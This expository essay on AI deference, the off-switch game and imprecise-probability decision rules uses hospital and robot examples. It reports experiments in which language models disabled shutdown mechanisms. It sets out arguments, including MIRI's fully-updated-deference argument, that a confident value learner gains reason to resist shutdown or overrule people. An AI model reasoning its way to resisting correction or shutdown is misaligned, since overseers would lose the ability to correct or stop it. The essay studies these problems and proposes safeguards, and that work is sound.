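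Even a modest penalty for asking can prevent a useful warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf will collapse if the robot grabs an item at high speed. The operator values the manoeuvre at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Without the sensor readings, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, expects a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the outcome, so the robot goes ahead and the load may fall.

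If the robot and the operator both understood a question as a warning, the operator would stop the robot. The robot sees only a 50 per cent chance that the operator has these priorities, but asking would still save 420 on average and cost 100. The operator therefore needs to know when the robot asks and what it is proposing.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to repeated decisions in which asking a question carries a penalty. They trained one language model as the agent and another as the overseer. The agent learned to ask, and the overseer to intervene, mainly at risky steps.

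### A machine that does not value learning

Neth accepts that machines should learn preferences from people, but denies that uncertainty guarantees deference. One of his two objections is that a machine may not want the information, because it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. A cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information, because the evidence could mislead it into a worse choice. Designers might want this caution, since many people share it.

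Exact Bayesian updating is too demanding for any computer in complicated problems, so real machines can only approximate it. Neth points out that if a machine has any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which refusing free information has a higher expected value than accepting it.

Benavoli and colleagues answer the computational point with 1,000 simulations. In each, a machine received 30 noisy preferences and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. Three ways of approximating its uncertainty led to similar decisions, while a machine with only a point estimate never deferred. This suggests that approximate updating is good enough in ordinary cases, but it does not restore the guarantee that Neth challenged.

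### A machine that may not learn what people want

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. People lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and misspeak, so a refusal may not mean that the action is bad. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Asking is then worth

(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

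which is below the 40 from booking at once if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent. With the original range of −40 to 60, the program would tolerate an error rate of up to 31 per cent. The more confident the machine already is, the fewer mistakes it takes for asking to stop being worthwhile.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring means accepting the answer as well as hearing it. With an error rate of 2 per cent, a refusal lowers the probability that the hotel would benefit the user from 90 to about 16 per cent. But the benefit would average 45 and the harm only 5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. A program free to ignore the refusal would therefore book the hotel anyway, and would lose nothing by asking.

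Neth concedes that overruling the person can be rational if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is probably just as hard. He also doubts that misleading answers are rare enough to ignore, and a single failure to defer could be irreversible.

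Observational equivalence strengthens this objection, because data cannot correct the part of the prior that matters. For example, two hospital assistants could receive the same unlimited answers about present-day patients and still, because of their priors, give H1 probabilities of 67 per cent and 98 per cent. As before, restricting the weakening drug is worth 6 if H1 is right and −9 if H3 is right. Both assistants assume that the hospital board picks the right policy nine times out of ten.

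| Probability of H1 | Restrict the drug at once | Let the board decide |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Only the first assistant defers, although no observation about present-day patients favours either prior. The board's reliability is just as hard to establish. If the board supports restriction nine times out of ten, it could be right 90 per cent of the time under H1 or 10 per cent of the time under H3. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this ambiguity between what people value and how well they pursue it.

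Benavoli and colleagues reply that people have no incentive to lie to a machine that is trying to help them. That removes one source of misleading answers in their model, but leaves honest mistakes and self-deception. They treat mistakes as noise, and find that deferring to a noisy person is only sometimes optimal.

### When people must rank incomparable options

Some apparent mistakes come from the way the machine asks. Suppose a doctor cares about both life-years and the worst off, but has no fixed exchange rate between them. One treatment is 6 points better than another for life-years but 4 points worse for the worst off. If the doctor has to choose, they may use whatever weighting comes to mind. They will pick the first treatment whenever life-years get more than 40 per cent of the weight. If that weight averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they will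 pick the first treatment about 84 per cent of the time and the second about 16 per cent.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks to the machine like someone with a single scale of values who makes random errors. The apparent errors are most frequent when the person's values conflict. In the example, a machine certain of the average weighting would rate the first treatment 1 point above the second and letting the doctor decide only 0.84 points above it, so the machine would act without asking. It would treat the doctor's reversals as evidence of unreliability, although the doctor had made no mistake. Chatbot developers usually collect preferences through such forced choices, a procedure that Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start".

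One remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable. The machine then learns several utility functions, one for each value, and ranks one option above another only if the first is better on all of them. If the person chooses consistently with their values, no other action is better than deferring, whether or not the machine is certain of those values.

Deferring can be unbeaten without being better than acting, because the two may be incomparable. In that case, the theorem does not imply that the machine should defer, and a designer would have to add a rule that it should. A machine that is certain of a person's values will still not defer if that person also makes real mistakes.

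### Ranking shutdown above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose a separate safeguard for instructions to shut down. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They want a machine that never blocks a shutdown people have ordered, never causes one they haven't ordered, and otherwise does its work well.

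A machine given a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction could still have a reason to resist it. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth up to 10, a machine that could complete eleven more tasks by staying on would gain up to 110 points. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus makes the machine useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, which leaves no basis for choosing the better task.

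The proposed solution is lexical priority. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and compares their value for the task only if they tie. No amount of useful work can outweigh disobedience. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking into the machine, because preference data may not teach it. For instance, if the data do not record whether someone had ordered a shutdown, the machine may learn that people usually want it on and then resist being switched off. How to build the ranking into a real system remains an open problem.

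Strict priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a machine that ranked the probability of compliance first would still give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability slightly.

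Lexical priority makes the machine obey a shutdown order regardless of its uncertainty and its prior, which addresses Neth's concern for that one instruction. It does not make the machine ask before it acts. The second hospital assistant could restrict the drug without consulting the board and violate no instruction, because nobody would have known to tell it to stop.

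## Would uncertainty that never resolves keep people in charge permanently?

The hospital assistant can never learn from its data whether H1 (life-years) or H3 (the same, except for the far future) is right. That might seem to make it safer, because a machine that defers when it is unsure what people value would always have a reason to defer if part of that doubt could never go away. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly concludes from the off-switch game that an AI agent should remain uncertain about what people want and preserve the channels through which they can correct or stop it.

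Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argue that permanent doubt would not have this effect. They call the obstacle the problem of fully updated deference, where "fully updated" describes a machine that has learned everything it can. The argument has five steps:

1. The machine chooses whatever has the highest expected value for people, given its current probabilities.
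2. It therefore defers only if people's decisions carry information about the values in doubt.
3. If they do, the machine can collect that information by watching people and asking questions. Afterwards their decisions tell it nothing new, and it can act alone.
4. If they don't, deferring gains nothing. The machine averages over the hypotheses it has left and acts on the average.
5. A machine that expects to learn people's values later already has a reason to prevent them from switching it off now.

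Russell, whose research group developed the off-switch game, accepts in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine can average out any uncertainty about its objective that it cannot resolve, which leaves it with the equivalent of one fixed objective. He adds that averaging is a mistake while more evidence can arrive, so his case for deference depends on people continuing to give the machine information.

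*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, Alignment Forum, 2023) likewise suggests that a machine is cautious because it expects to learn more about its objective, not because it is uncertain. With a fixed list of hypotheses, the machine eventually stops expecting to learn much more. The assistant began with 1.52 bits of uncertainty, so the total expected information gain from any series of questions is at most 1.52 bits. At most 15 questions in a series could have an expected gain of 0.1 bits each.

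### Why learning can work against deference

Suppose again that restricting the weakening drug is worth 6 if H1 is right and −9 if H3 is right, and that H1 has a probability of 2/3. This time, the hospital board has some insight into which is right and picks the right policy nine times out of ten. The assistant could find out which hypothesis is right by watching the board for long enough.

| | If H1 is right | If H3 is right | Expected payoff |
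|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the drug at once | 6 | −9 | 1 |
| Let the board decide | 5.4 | −0.9 | 3.3 |
| Stay on, learn which is right, then act | 6 | 0 | 4 |

If the assistant had to choose between the options in the first two rows, it would defer. But the option in the third row is better than the one in the second under both hypotheses, so the assistant has no reason under either hypothesis to accept a permanent shutdown.

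Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the off-switch game. In their model, the machine learns about its objective only from the person's decision about the switch. They note that if it had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The robot that Milli and colleagues studied follows the same pattern. It obeys less as it learns, and in the long run it does what people say only when it would have done the same thing anyway.

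### How reliable does the person have to be?

Now suppose that the assistant has learned all it can and still gives H1 a probability of 2/3. Let q be the probability that the board picks the right policy, whichever hypothesis is true. Deferring is then worth

(2/3) × 6q − (1/3) × 9(1 − q) = 7q − 3.

Acting at once is worth 1, so deferring is better only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the board decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 0.5.

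A board that is right more than 57 per cent of the time overall may still give the assistant no reason to defer. If the board has the same odds as the assistant and no other information, it will always restrict the drug. It will be right with probability 2/3, but deferring to it is worth the same as acting. Let a be the probability that the board restricts the drug if H1 is right, and b the probability that it does so if H3 is right. Deferring is then worth 4a − 3b. If the board knows nothing that separates the hypotheses, a equals b and deferring is worth a, which is never more than 1, the value of acting. So deferring can be worth more than acting only if the board's decisions depend on which hypothesis is true.

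The threshold also rises with the assistant's confidence.

| Probability of H1 | Value of acting alone | Reliability above which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 67% | 1 | 57% |
| 80% | 3 | 73% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 86% |
| 98% | 5.7 | 97% |

A higher threshold is reasonable if the confidence comes from evidence, but the threshold rises just as much even when the confidence comes only from the designer's choice of prior.

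### Does the fault lie in the prior?

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. This doubt doesn't make the machine accept a shutdown, because it is already certain that it should make paperclips. It asks people for the colour, kills them all and makes red paperclips.

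Russell objects that a machine could end up like this only if its prior gave probability zero to everything people might want besides paperclips. He adds that if the machine maximised a slightly wrong objective that still gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value, they would probably be much better off than through their own efforts.

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, developed the point about the prior in a separate reply. He argues that if the true values have a positive prior probability, we should ask whether the machine is right to refuse. In the example with the board, if H1 or H3 is true, people get more of what they value when the assistant stays on. The refusal is harmful only if the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

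Suppose consent matters a great deal to people, but none of the assistant's hypotheses gives it any value, and the assistant has started treating patients without asking them. When a doctor reaches for the off switch, the assistant will infer that the doctor has made a mistake. Objections could have corrected the assistant if it had started with even a 0.1 per cent prior on the hypothesis that consent matters. If objections are nine times as likely when consent matters as when it doesn't, four independent objections would raise that probability to 87 per cent.

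Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write a prior that avoids this kind of failure. He expects any learning rule people now know how to state would end up with an average far from human values, even after every observation worth making. The machine would stop learning when further evidence was no longer worth collecting, which could happen long before it was certain. According to the essay, the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

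Observational equivalence makes that outcome easier to reach than Vendrov's condition suggests. H3 is among the assistant's hypotheses, but if it is true and nobody has better information, the assistant will still restrict the drug and lose 9. A good prior therefore has to give the true hypothesis a positive probability and also set sensible odds within each group of equivalent hypotheses.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Vendrov's reply. He wrote that many people who work on the problem expect designers to get the prior wrong or human values to be unidentifiable from the available data. They hoped that a corrigible machine, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, would spare them from solving those problems. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about values cannot spare them this work in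 the long run. But he thinks it unlikely that realistic uncertainty would lead a machine to kill everyone, since people obviously don't want that.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, calls the uncertainty a red herring. He argues that specifying a learning rule that converges on a desirable goal merely restates the problem of specifying the goal. Russell answers this kind of objection by comparing the rule to a correct algorithm for square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But unless the rule is perfect, the machine it produces would need correction and would not accept it.

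In comments on michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah says that he does not find fully updated deference very compelling. His two other worries about such a superintelligent machine are that it seems hard to guarantee that the prior includes the truth, and hard to interpret observations correctly, because the likelihood linking behaviour to values is a designer's choice rather than a fact about the world. If both problems went away, he would be content with a machine that prevented people from shutting it down, which would be "aligned but not corrigible".

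The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, since neither expects uncertainty alone to keep people in charge permanently. Vendrov and Shah defend a machine that eventually stops deferring because it has good reason to trust its own conclusions, while Yudkowsky expects the machine to stop deferring whether or not its conclusions deserve trust.

Errors in a machine's model can also remove the incentive much earlier. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible reward functions leaves a value-learning system with no reason to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

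### Values that change or are still in the making

The argument for fully updated deference assumes that there is a fixed amount to learn, but people's values change. Suppose that restriction is worth 6 while people hold H1 and −9 while they hold H3, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they will switch from one view to the other. An assistant that is certain of H1 today would be 97.1 per cent sure of it after three years and 96.1 per cent after four. If the board reports people's current values correctly 95 per cent of the time, deferring to the board becomes worthwhile once the assistant's confidence falls below 96.6 per cent, which happens after four years. If the chance of a switch were 5 per cent a year, it would happen after one.

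Continuing change can thus provide a permanent reason to consult people, though only from time to time. It also raises the question of whose values count, and Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should help people as they are then, as they will be in 2035, or as some average of the two. A machine that treats a change of view as a mistake will not follow the new view. Russell also warns that a machine could gradually influence people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, in which case consulting people would protect them less and less.

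*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) takes a more radical view, that ethics is always a "work in progress". According to the paper, much of the work on aligning machines with human values instead assumes that a final answer to how we should live is available in principle. If the paper is right, no machine can finish learning what people value, because people have not finished working it out.

Ruth Chang's view of hard choices gives a more specific reason for leaving some choices to people. She holds that when two options are on a par, committing to one creates a new reason to choose it. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that someone who is merely uncertain which option is better may toss a coin, but that this is never acceptable for a hard choice between options on a par. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she accepts that a machine could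 predict what somebody would commit to. But if the machine acts on the prediction and the person never commits, human and machine values diverge.

This replies directly to step 3. Before the person commits, the machine has nothing to learn about which option is better, and the person's choice then makes a difference that no prediction could make. Even a fully informed machine would therefore have to leave the choice to them. Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and present them to people. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, she describes this as expensive but necessary for alignment.

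But Chang's reply covers only choices between options on a par, and a designer would need a way to recognise those choices. The assistant cannot tell from its uncertainty between H1 and H3 whether one of them is true or neither option is better. Chang also distinguishes committing from drifting, as when somebody slides into a relationship without deciding to make a life with the other person. A hospital board that routinely approved the assistant's proposals would be drifting, and its approval would not create the reasons she describes.

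### Knowledge that people cannot pass on

People may know things they can use in a decision but cannot explain. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how she knows. The assistant cannot get that knowledge from her by asking, so it has a reason to let her decide.

Garber and colleagues prove the converse, that if the person can communicate everything they have observed, there is a best policy in which the machine never defers. In their file-deletion example, the best average payoff without communication was 1.75. If the user could first tell the assistant which operating system version the computer runs, the assistant would run only compatible code and never have to ask permission, for an average payoff of 2.

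People's decisions may reveal knowledge they cannot put into words. If the assistant sees the same patients as the nurse and records what she does, it may learn to predict her judgment, though neither of them can explain it. Her advantage lasts only while she notices something the assistant's sensors miss or while the record of her decisions is too short to learn from. In the H1 and H3 case, it is also unclear what unspoken knowledge anyone could have about the value of lives three centuries away.

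### A long wait, and doubt about the machine's own reasoning

Even if deference must eventually end, it may last so long that its end makes little practical difference. Christiano reports that Russell hopes cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best current estimate of human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

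Step 5 is the difficulty for this hope. While it is learning, the assistant could let the board decide, and it could take over afterwards. If learning takes half the relevant period and the payoffs build up evenly, this plan is worth 0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.65, which is more than the 3.3 from letting the board decide throughout. A longer wait makes the advantage smaller but never removes it, so the assistant would cooperate while learning and still have a reason to resist a permanent shutdown.

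Russell replies that "keep observing" is itself an action. A machine that isn't sure people would allow it to keep observing, perhaps because observing uses scarce resources, has a reason to ask about that too. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with letting it continue. Yudkowsky answers that the machine can foresee that it will eventually stop learning and act, and will protect itself now to make sure it can.

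Another way to prolong deference is to make the assistant doubt its own reasoning. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure of H1 but sees a 10 per cent chance that its whole method of reasoning is faulty, in which case it considers H1 and H3 equally likely. Its overall probability for H1 becomes 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93.2 per cent. For the assistant to defer, the board now has to be right about 90 per cent of the time instead of 97. This doubt makes the assistant more willing to defer, but it enters the calculation like any other probability, so the assistant still has no reason to defer to a sufficiently unreliable board.

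MIRI considers a deeper kind of self-doubt, in which the machine believes that its conclusions about values will be wrong even after it has allowed for the evidence that they are wrong. This raises the question of why it would not correct the conclusions and trust the corrected version. MIRI compares the machine's situation to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which an excellent predictor tells you that whichever of two cities you choose is where you will die. Decision theories differ on what to do, and it isn't clear that any of them would produce a machine that accepts shutdown.

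A commenter in a later online discussion of Ngo's criticism is more optimistic. If a machine thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that people would try to shut it down, and they then tried, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete and look for new ones. This would help with the assistant that ignored consent, if it had not already concluded that people were unreliable. It would not help with H1 and H3, because the assistant would expect people to protest against restricting the drug if H3 were true, and also if H1 were true and people were short-sighted.

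### Reasons that do not depend on the machine's doubt

In most of these attempts to preserve deference, the machine still does whatever it expects to be best for people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference more broadly, to include a machine that leaves certain decisions to people even when it believes it understands better than they do what is right or what they will later prefer. Such a machine needs a reason to defer other than its own uncertainty.

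One such reason is that people may be entitled to decide. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is best still needs the patient's consent. Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, rejects the view that ethics is about satisfying as many preferences as possible and stresses the importance of procedures. The issue is already being debated publicly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI had spoken out against the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he favours surrendering human free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, as Castro (2026) reported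 in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

A reward learner could discover that people value deciding for themselves. It would then defer because it was sure of that value, but it would still weigh it against everything else in its reward function. Suppose the assistant is 98 per cent sure of H1, and the board is right only half the time. Acting is worth 5.7 and deferring 2.85, so the assistant will defer only if it values the board's right to decide at more than 2.85. With ten times as much at stake, it would have to value that right at more than 28.5. To protect the board's authority whatever the stakes, a designer would have to treat it as a limit on what the assistant may do, much as lexical priority does for shutdown orders.

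Consent justifies the decision about the drug less well than it justifies surgery. The people with the most to lose from free prescribing will live three centuries from now and cannot consent. The board may have legitimate authority over its own hospital, but that doesn't entitle it to speak for those people.

Accountability is a separate reason to leave decisions to people. A board can explain its policy in public and be sued, and its members can lose their seats. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in 2008 that automated decisions often override due process, and Frank Pasquale has called for rules that make robots and algorithms traceable to their creators. These arguments apply even if the machine is usually right. But they apply only if the board understands the decision and can refuse it, since otherwise it would take the blame for choices it did not really make.

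Designers can also make accepting oversight a goal in itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes to that goal, whether or not the machine is uncertain about human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a proof that plain reward maximisers can fail to be corrigible. Carey recommends designs whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as that one small module is correct, which engineers can verify, instead of on a complete prior over human values.

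With oversight built in, a mistaken prior no longer determines whether the machine defers, but the quality of the overseers matters more. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid and lets a single person decide whether to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die as a result. Designers therefore have to decide who can order a shutdown and how many people must agree. If three people are each right nine times out of ten and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97 per cent of the time.

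## Should unresolvable value uncertainty be represented by a set of probabilities?

The hospital assistant's odds between H1 (life-years) and H3 (the same, except for the far future) stay at the values set by the designer's prior, yet its recommendation about the drug that weakens with use depends on those odds. Let q be the probability of H3. With the earlier payoffs of 6 if H1 is right and −9 if H3 is right, restricting the drug has an expected value of 6(1 − q) − 9q = 6 − 15q. This is better than leaving the rules unchanged, which is worth 0, only if q is below 0.4.

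*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) reports that economists increasingly respond to this problem by replacing the single prior with a set of priors. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) cites another complaint about single probabilities, that they cannot distinguish indifference from ignorance. Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign a probability of one-half both to a fair coin landing heads and to *kichwa* meaning "head", even though only the second assignment reflects ignorance.

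### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. As Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, recount, the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the name for sets that are closed and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of its members), and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. If C is the set, the lower and upper probabilities of an event A are

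lower P(A) = the smallest P(A) over all P in C,
upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A).

The lower expectation of an action is likewise its smallest expected value under any distribution in C, and the upper expectation is its largest.

In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) interprets such a set as representing the believer's judgements, where the believer makes a judgement only if every distribution in the set agrees on it. Suppose the hospital's designer considers any probability from 0.1 to 0.6 reasonable for H3. The assistant then judges that H3 has a probability of at least 0.1, but makes no judgement about whether H1 is more probable than H3. The expected value of restriction ranges from −3 at q = 0.6 to 4.5 at q = 0.1.

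The assistant learns by applying Bayes' theorem to each distribution separately. Answers about present-day patients do not change q in any of them, so they will never narrow the range of −3 to 4.5.

### Choosing with a range

A range of expected values does not determine a choice, so the assistant needs a decision rule. The main candidates disagree about the drug.

| Rule | Restrict the drug | Do nothing | Recommendation |
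|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: pick the highest lower expectation | −3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret: pick the smallest worst shortfall | 3 | 4.5 | Restrict |
| E-admissibility: allow whatever is best under some distribution | Best if q is below 0.4 | Best if q is above 0.4 | Either |
| Maximality: allow whatever no single alternative beats under every distribution | Unbeaten | Unbeaten | Either |

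An option's regret is how far it falls short of the better of the two options under the same distribution. Restriction has a regret of 3 at q = 0.6, and doing nothing has a regret of 4.5 at q = 0.1.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but can disagree when there are more. Suppose the hospital could restrict the drug in half its wards, at an extra administrative cost of 0.5. The expected value of this option would be 2.5 − 7.5q. Maximality allows it because it beats doing nothing at q = 0.1 and beats full restriction at q = 0.6. E-admissibility rules it out because it is not the best of the three options at any value of q.

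The choice under a regret rule also depends on which possibilities are compared. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) study central banks whose data are consistent with several accounts of the economy. One of their rules picks the option with the smallest worst regret across every possibility consistent with the data, without limits on how probable each possibility is. For the drug, the worst regret is 9 for restriction (if H3 is right) and 6 for doing nothing (if H1 is right), so the choice under this rule is to do nothing.

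Maximin has a more serious problem when the uncertainty concerns values. Behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every reward under H3, but such a constant can change what maximin recommends. If the designer adds 9 to both outcomes under H3, restriction has a reward of 6 under H1 and 0 under H3, while doing nothing has a reward of 0 under H1 and 9 under H3. The lowest expected reward becomes 2.4 for restriction and 0.9 for doing nothing, so maximin now recommends restriction. The constant does not affect the other rules in the table, because they use only differences between options. Like ordinary averaging, they still need a common scale for H1 and H3.

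### When learning widens the range

Evidence can make a credal set less precise no matter what the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, illustrates it with a 2010 puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true. You know nothing about A, so your probabilities for it range from 0 to 1. Jack paints over the coin, then writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side.

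Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly one-half under every distribution. If the coin lands with "A" facing up, it has landed heads only if A is true, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If it lands with "not A" facing up, it has landed heads only if A is false, and the range is the same. You therefore know in advance that looking at the coin will widen the probability of heads from exactly one-half to the full range.

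Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $100 or losing $90. Before looking at the coin, the bet is worth $5 on average. After looking, its expected value is anywhere between −$90 and $100, so somebody who follows maximin will refuse it. Foreseeing this, they would pay almost $5 to avoid looking, even though looking is free. By Good's theorem, nobody with a single prior would do this. Molinari shows that maximality permits paying a small price to avoid the evidence, but cites a proof by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that it also always permits accepting free evidence.

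One remedy is to choose a whole plan before the evidence arrives. The plan "bet regardless of how the coin lands" is worth $5 under every distribution, so a maximin agent would adopt it. But the agent will find it hard to stick to the plan, because the bet will look bad under its updated beliefs.

Lim shows which sets of probabilities cause problems for an agent that updates first and then applies maximin. In the motivating example, a policy had an average effect of either −2 or +2 in a study population, with equal probability. Its effect elsewhere may differ from that by up to 1, but the decision-maker expects the effect elsewhere to average zero, so approving the policy is worth 0. Suppose a test will identify the study effect correctly 80 per cent of the time. After a bad result, the expected effect elsewhere is between −1.8 and −0.6, and after a good one it is between 0.6 and 1.8. The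 worst cases are −1.8 and 0.6, which average −0.6. The prospect of the test therefore lowers the value of approval from 0 to −0.6, and a more accurate test would lower it further.

This happens because the effect is large in the worst case after bad news and small in the worst case after good news, although the original belief tied the two sizes together. Lim proves that the updated sets average back to the original one if and only if each class of observationally equivalent hypotheses has one fixed probability and a separate range for how that probability divides within the class.

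The hospital's set can have this form. Before any answers, the assistant gives the pair H1 and H3 a probability of 0.6, and H3's share of that is between 0.1 and 0.6, so H3 has a probability between 0.06 and 0.36. There is a 0.6 chance that unlimited answers will leave H3 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, and a 0.4 chance that they will reduce it to zero. These outcomes average to the original range of 0.06 to 0.36. Lim also extends a theorem by David Blackwell to sets of this form. The extension implies that better data about which class is right never make a maximin agent worse off on average. Planning ahead and deciding afterwards can still give different recommendations, but Lim regards the difference as genuine caution, because it no longer involves beliefs that the agent had excluded.

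### Ranges that never narrow

A set can also be too wide to learn from, a problem called belief inertia. Suppose the assistant starts with a range of probabilities for H1 against H2, and each answer "A" multiplies the odds by four. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) gives a general formula for the resulting bounds. With two hypotheses, it reduces to

lower posterior of H1 = lower prior of H1 × L₁ / (lower prior of H1 × L₁ + upper prior of H2 × L₂),

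where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the answers under H1 and H2. If the lower prior is zero, the lower posterior is zero whatever the answers are.

| Prior range for H1 | After "A" leads by two | After "A" leads by five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.64 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

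The last row stays the same even if the set excludes 0 and 1. Evidence changes every distribution in the set, but however much evidence there is, some distribution started so close to zero that it has barely changed.

Inertia is a fault when comparing H1 with H2, because people's answers could settle the matter, but it is accurate when comparing H1 with H3. This suggests keeping a single prior where data can correct it and using a set of priors only where they cannot. Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa developed a method of this kind. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) explains that their method allows every possible distribution for the part that the data do not determine. The set of posterior means then converges to the smallest interval or convex region that contains the identified set.

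Allowing every distribution can prevent a reward learner from learning from a new feedback channel. Suppose the hospital finds a trustworthy question about the distant future. The answer "A" has probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H3. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, a thousand such answers would leave the range unchanged. If q is instead between 0.1 and 0.6, a single "A" lowers the range to between 0.03 and 0.27. Restriction is then worth between 1.9 and 5.6, and it is the recommended choice under every rule in the earlier table.

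### A machine that cannot decide

A machine that acts only when one option is clearly better may never act at all. Benavoli and colleagues note that their machine, which has several utility functions, "remains undecided" and takes no action when no option is better on all of them. For the hospital, taking no action amounts to choosing free prescription, one of the two disputed policies.

Letting the machine pick any permissible option avoids paralysis but can produce a bad sequence of choices. It could restrict the drug this year, harming present-day patients, and lift the restriction next year, before future patients have benefited. Leaving the rules unchanged throughout would have been better under both H1 and H3. The machine could avoid this by committing to a whole policy, or by using minimax regret to choose among the permissible options.

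### Do imprecise agents value evidence?

White's puzzle was part of an argument against credal sets. If you know that your better-informed future self will have a certain attitude, it seems you should adopt it now. But in the puzzle you know that your probabilities for heads will later range from 0 to 1, and you should still assign heads a probability of one-half today.

Molinari endorses other philosophers' reply that the range alone does not describe an attitude. After "A" lands face up, heads is exactly as probable as A, and after "not A" does, heads is exactly as probable as A's being false. These are different states of belief with the same range, so there is no single future attitude to adopt in advance.

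Molinari's positive case uses a principle called Strong Total Trust. A bet is desirable to an agent if its expected value is positive under every distribution in the agent's credal set. Under the principle, the agent defers to an expert if, for every bet, learning that the expert finds the bet desirable would make it desirable to the agent. Molinari proves that an agent with a credal set always defers in this sense to its future self, once that self has learned which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. The proof assumes finitely many possibilities, each with positive probability under every distribution in the set.

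The principle is equivalent to a condition on choices between two options, with one treated as the default. The agent lets the expert choose, and the expert switches from the default only if the other option is better under every distribution in the expert's set. If there is any chance of a switch, the agent must prefer this arrangement to taking the default.

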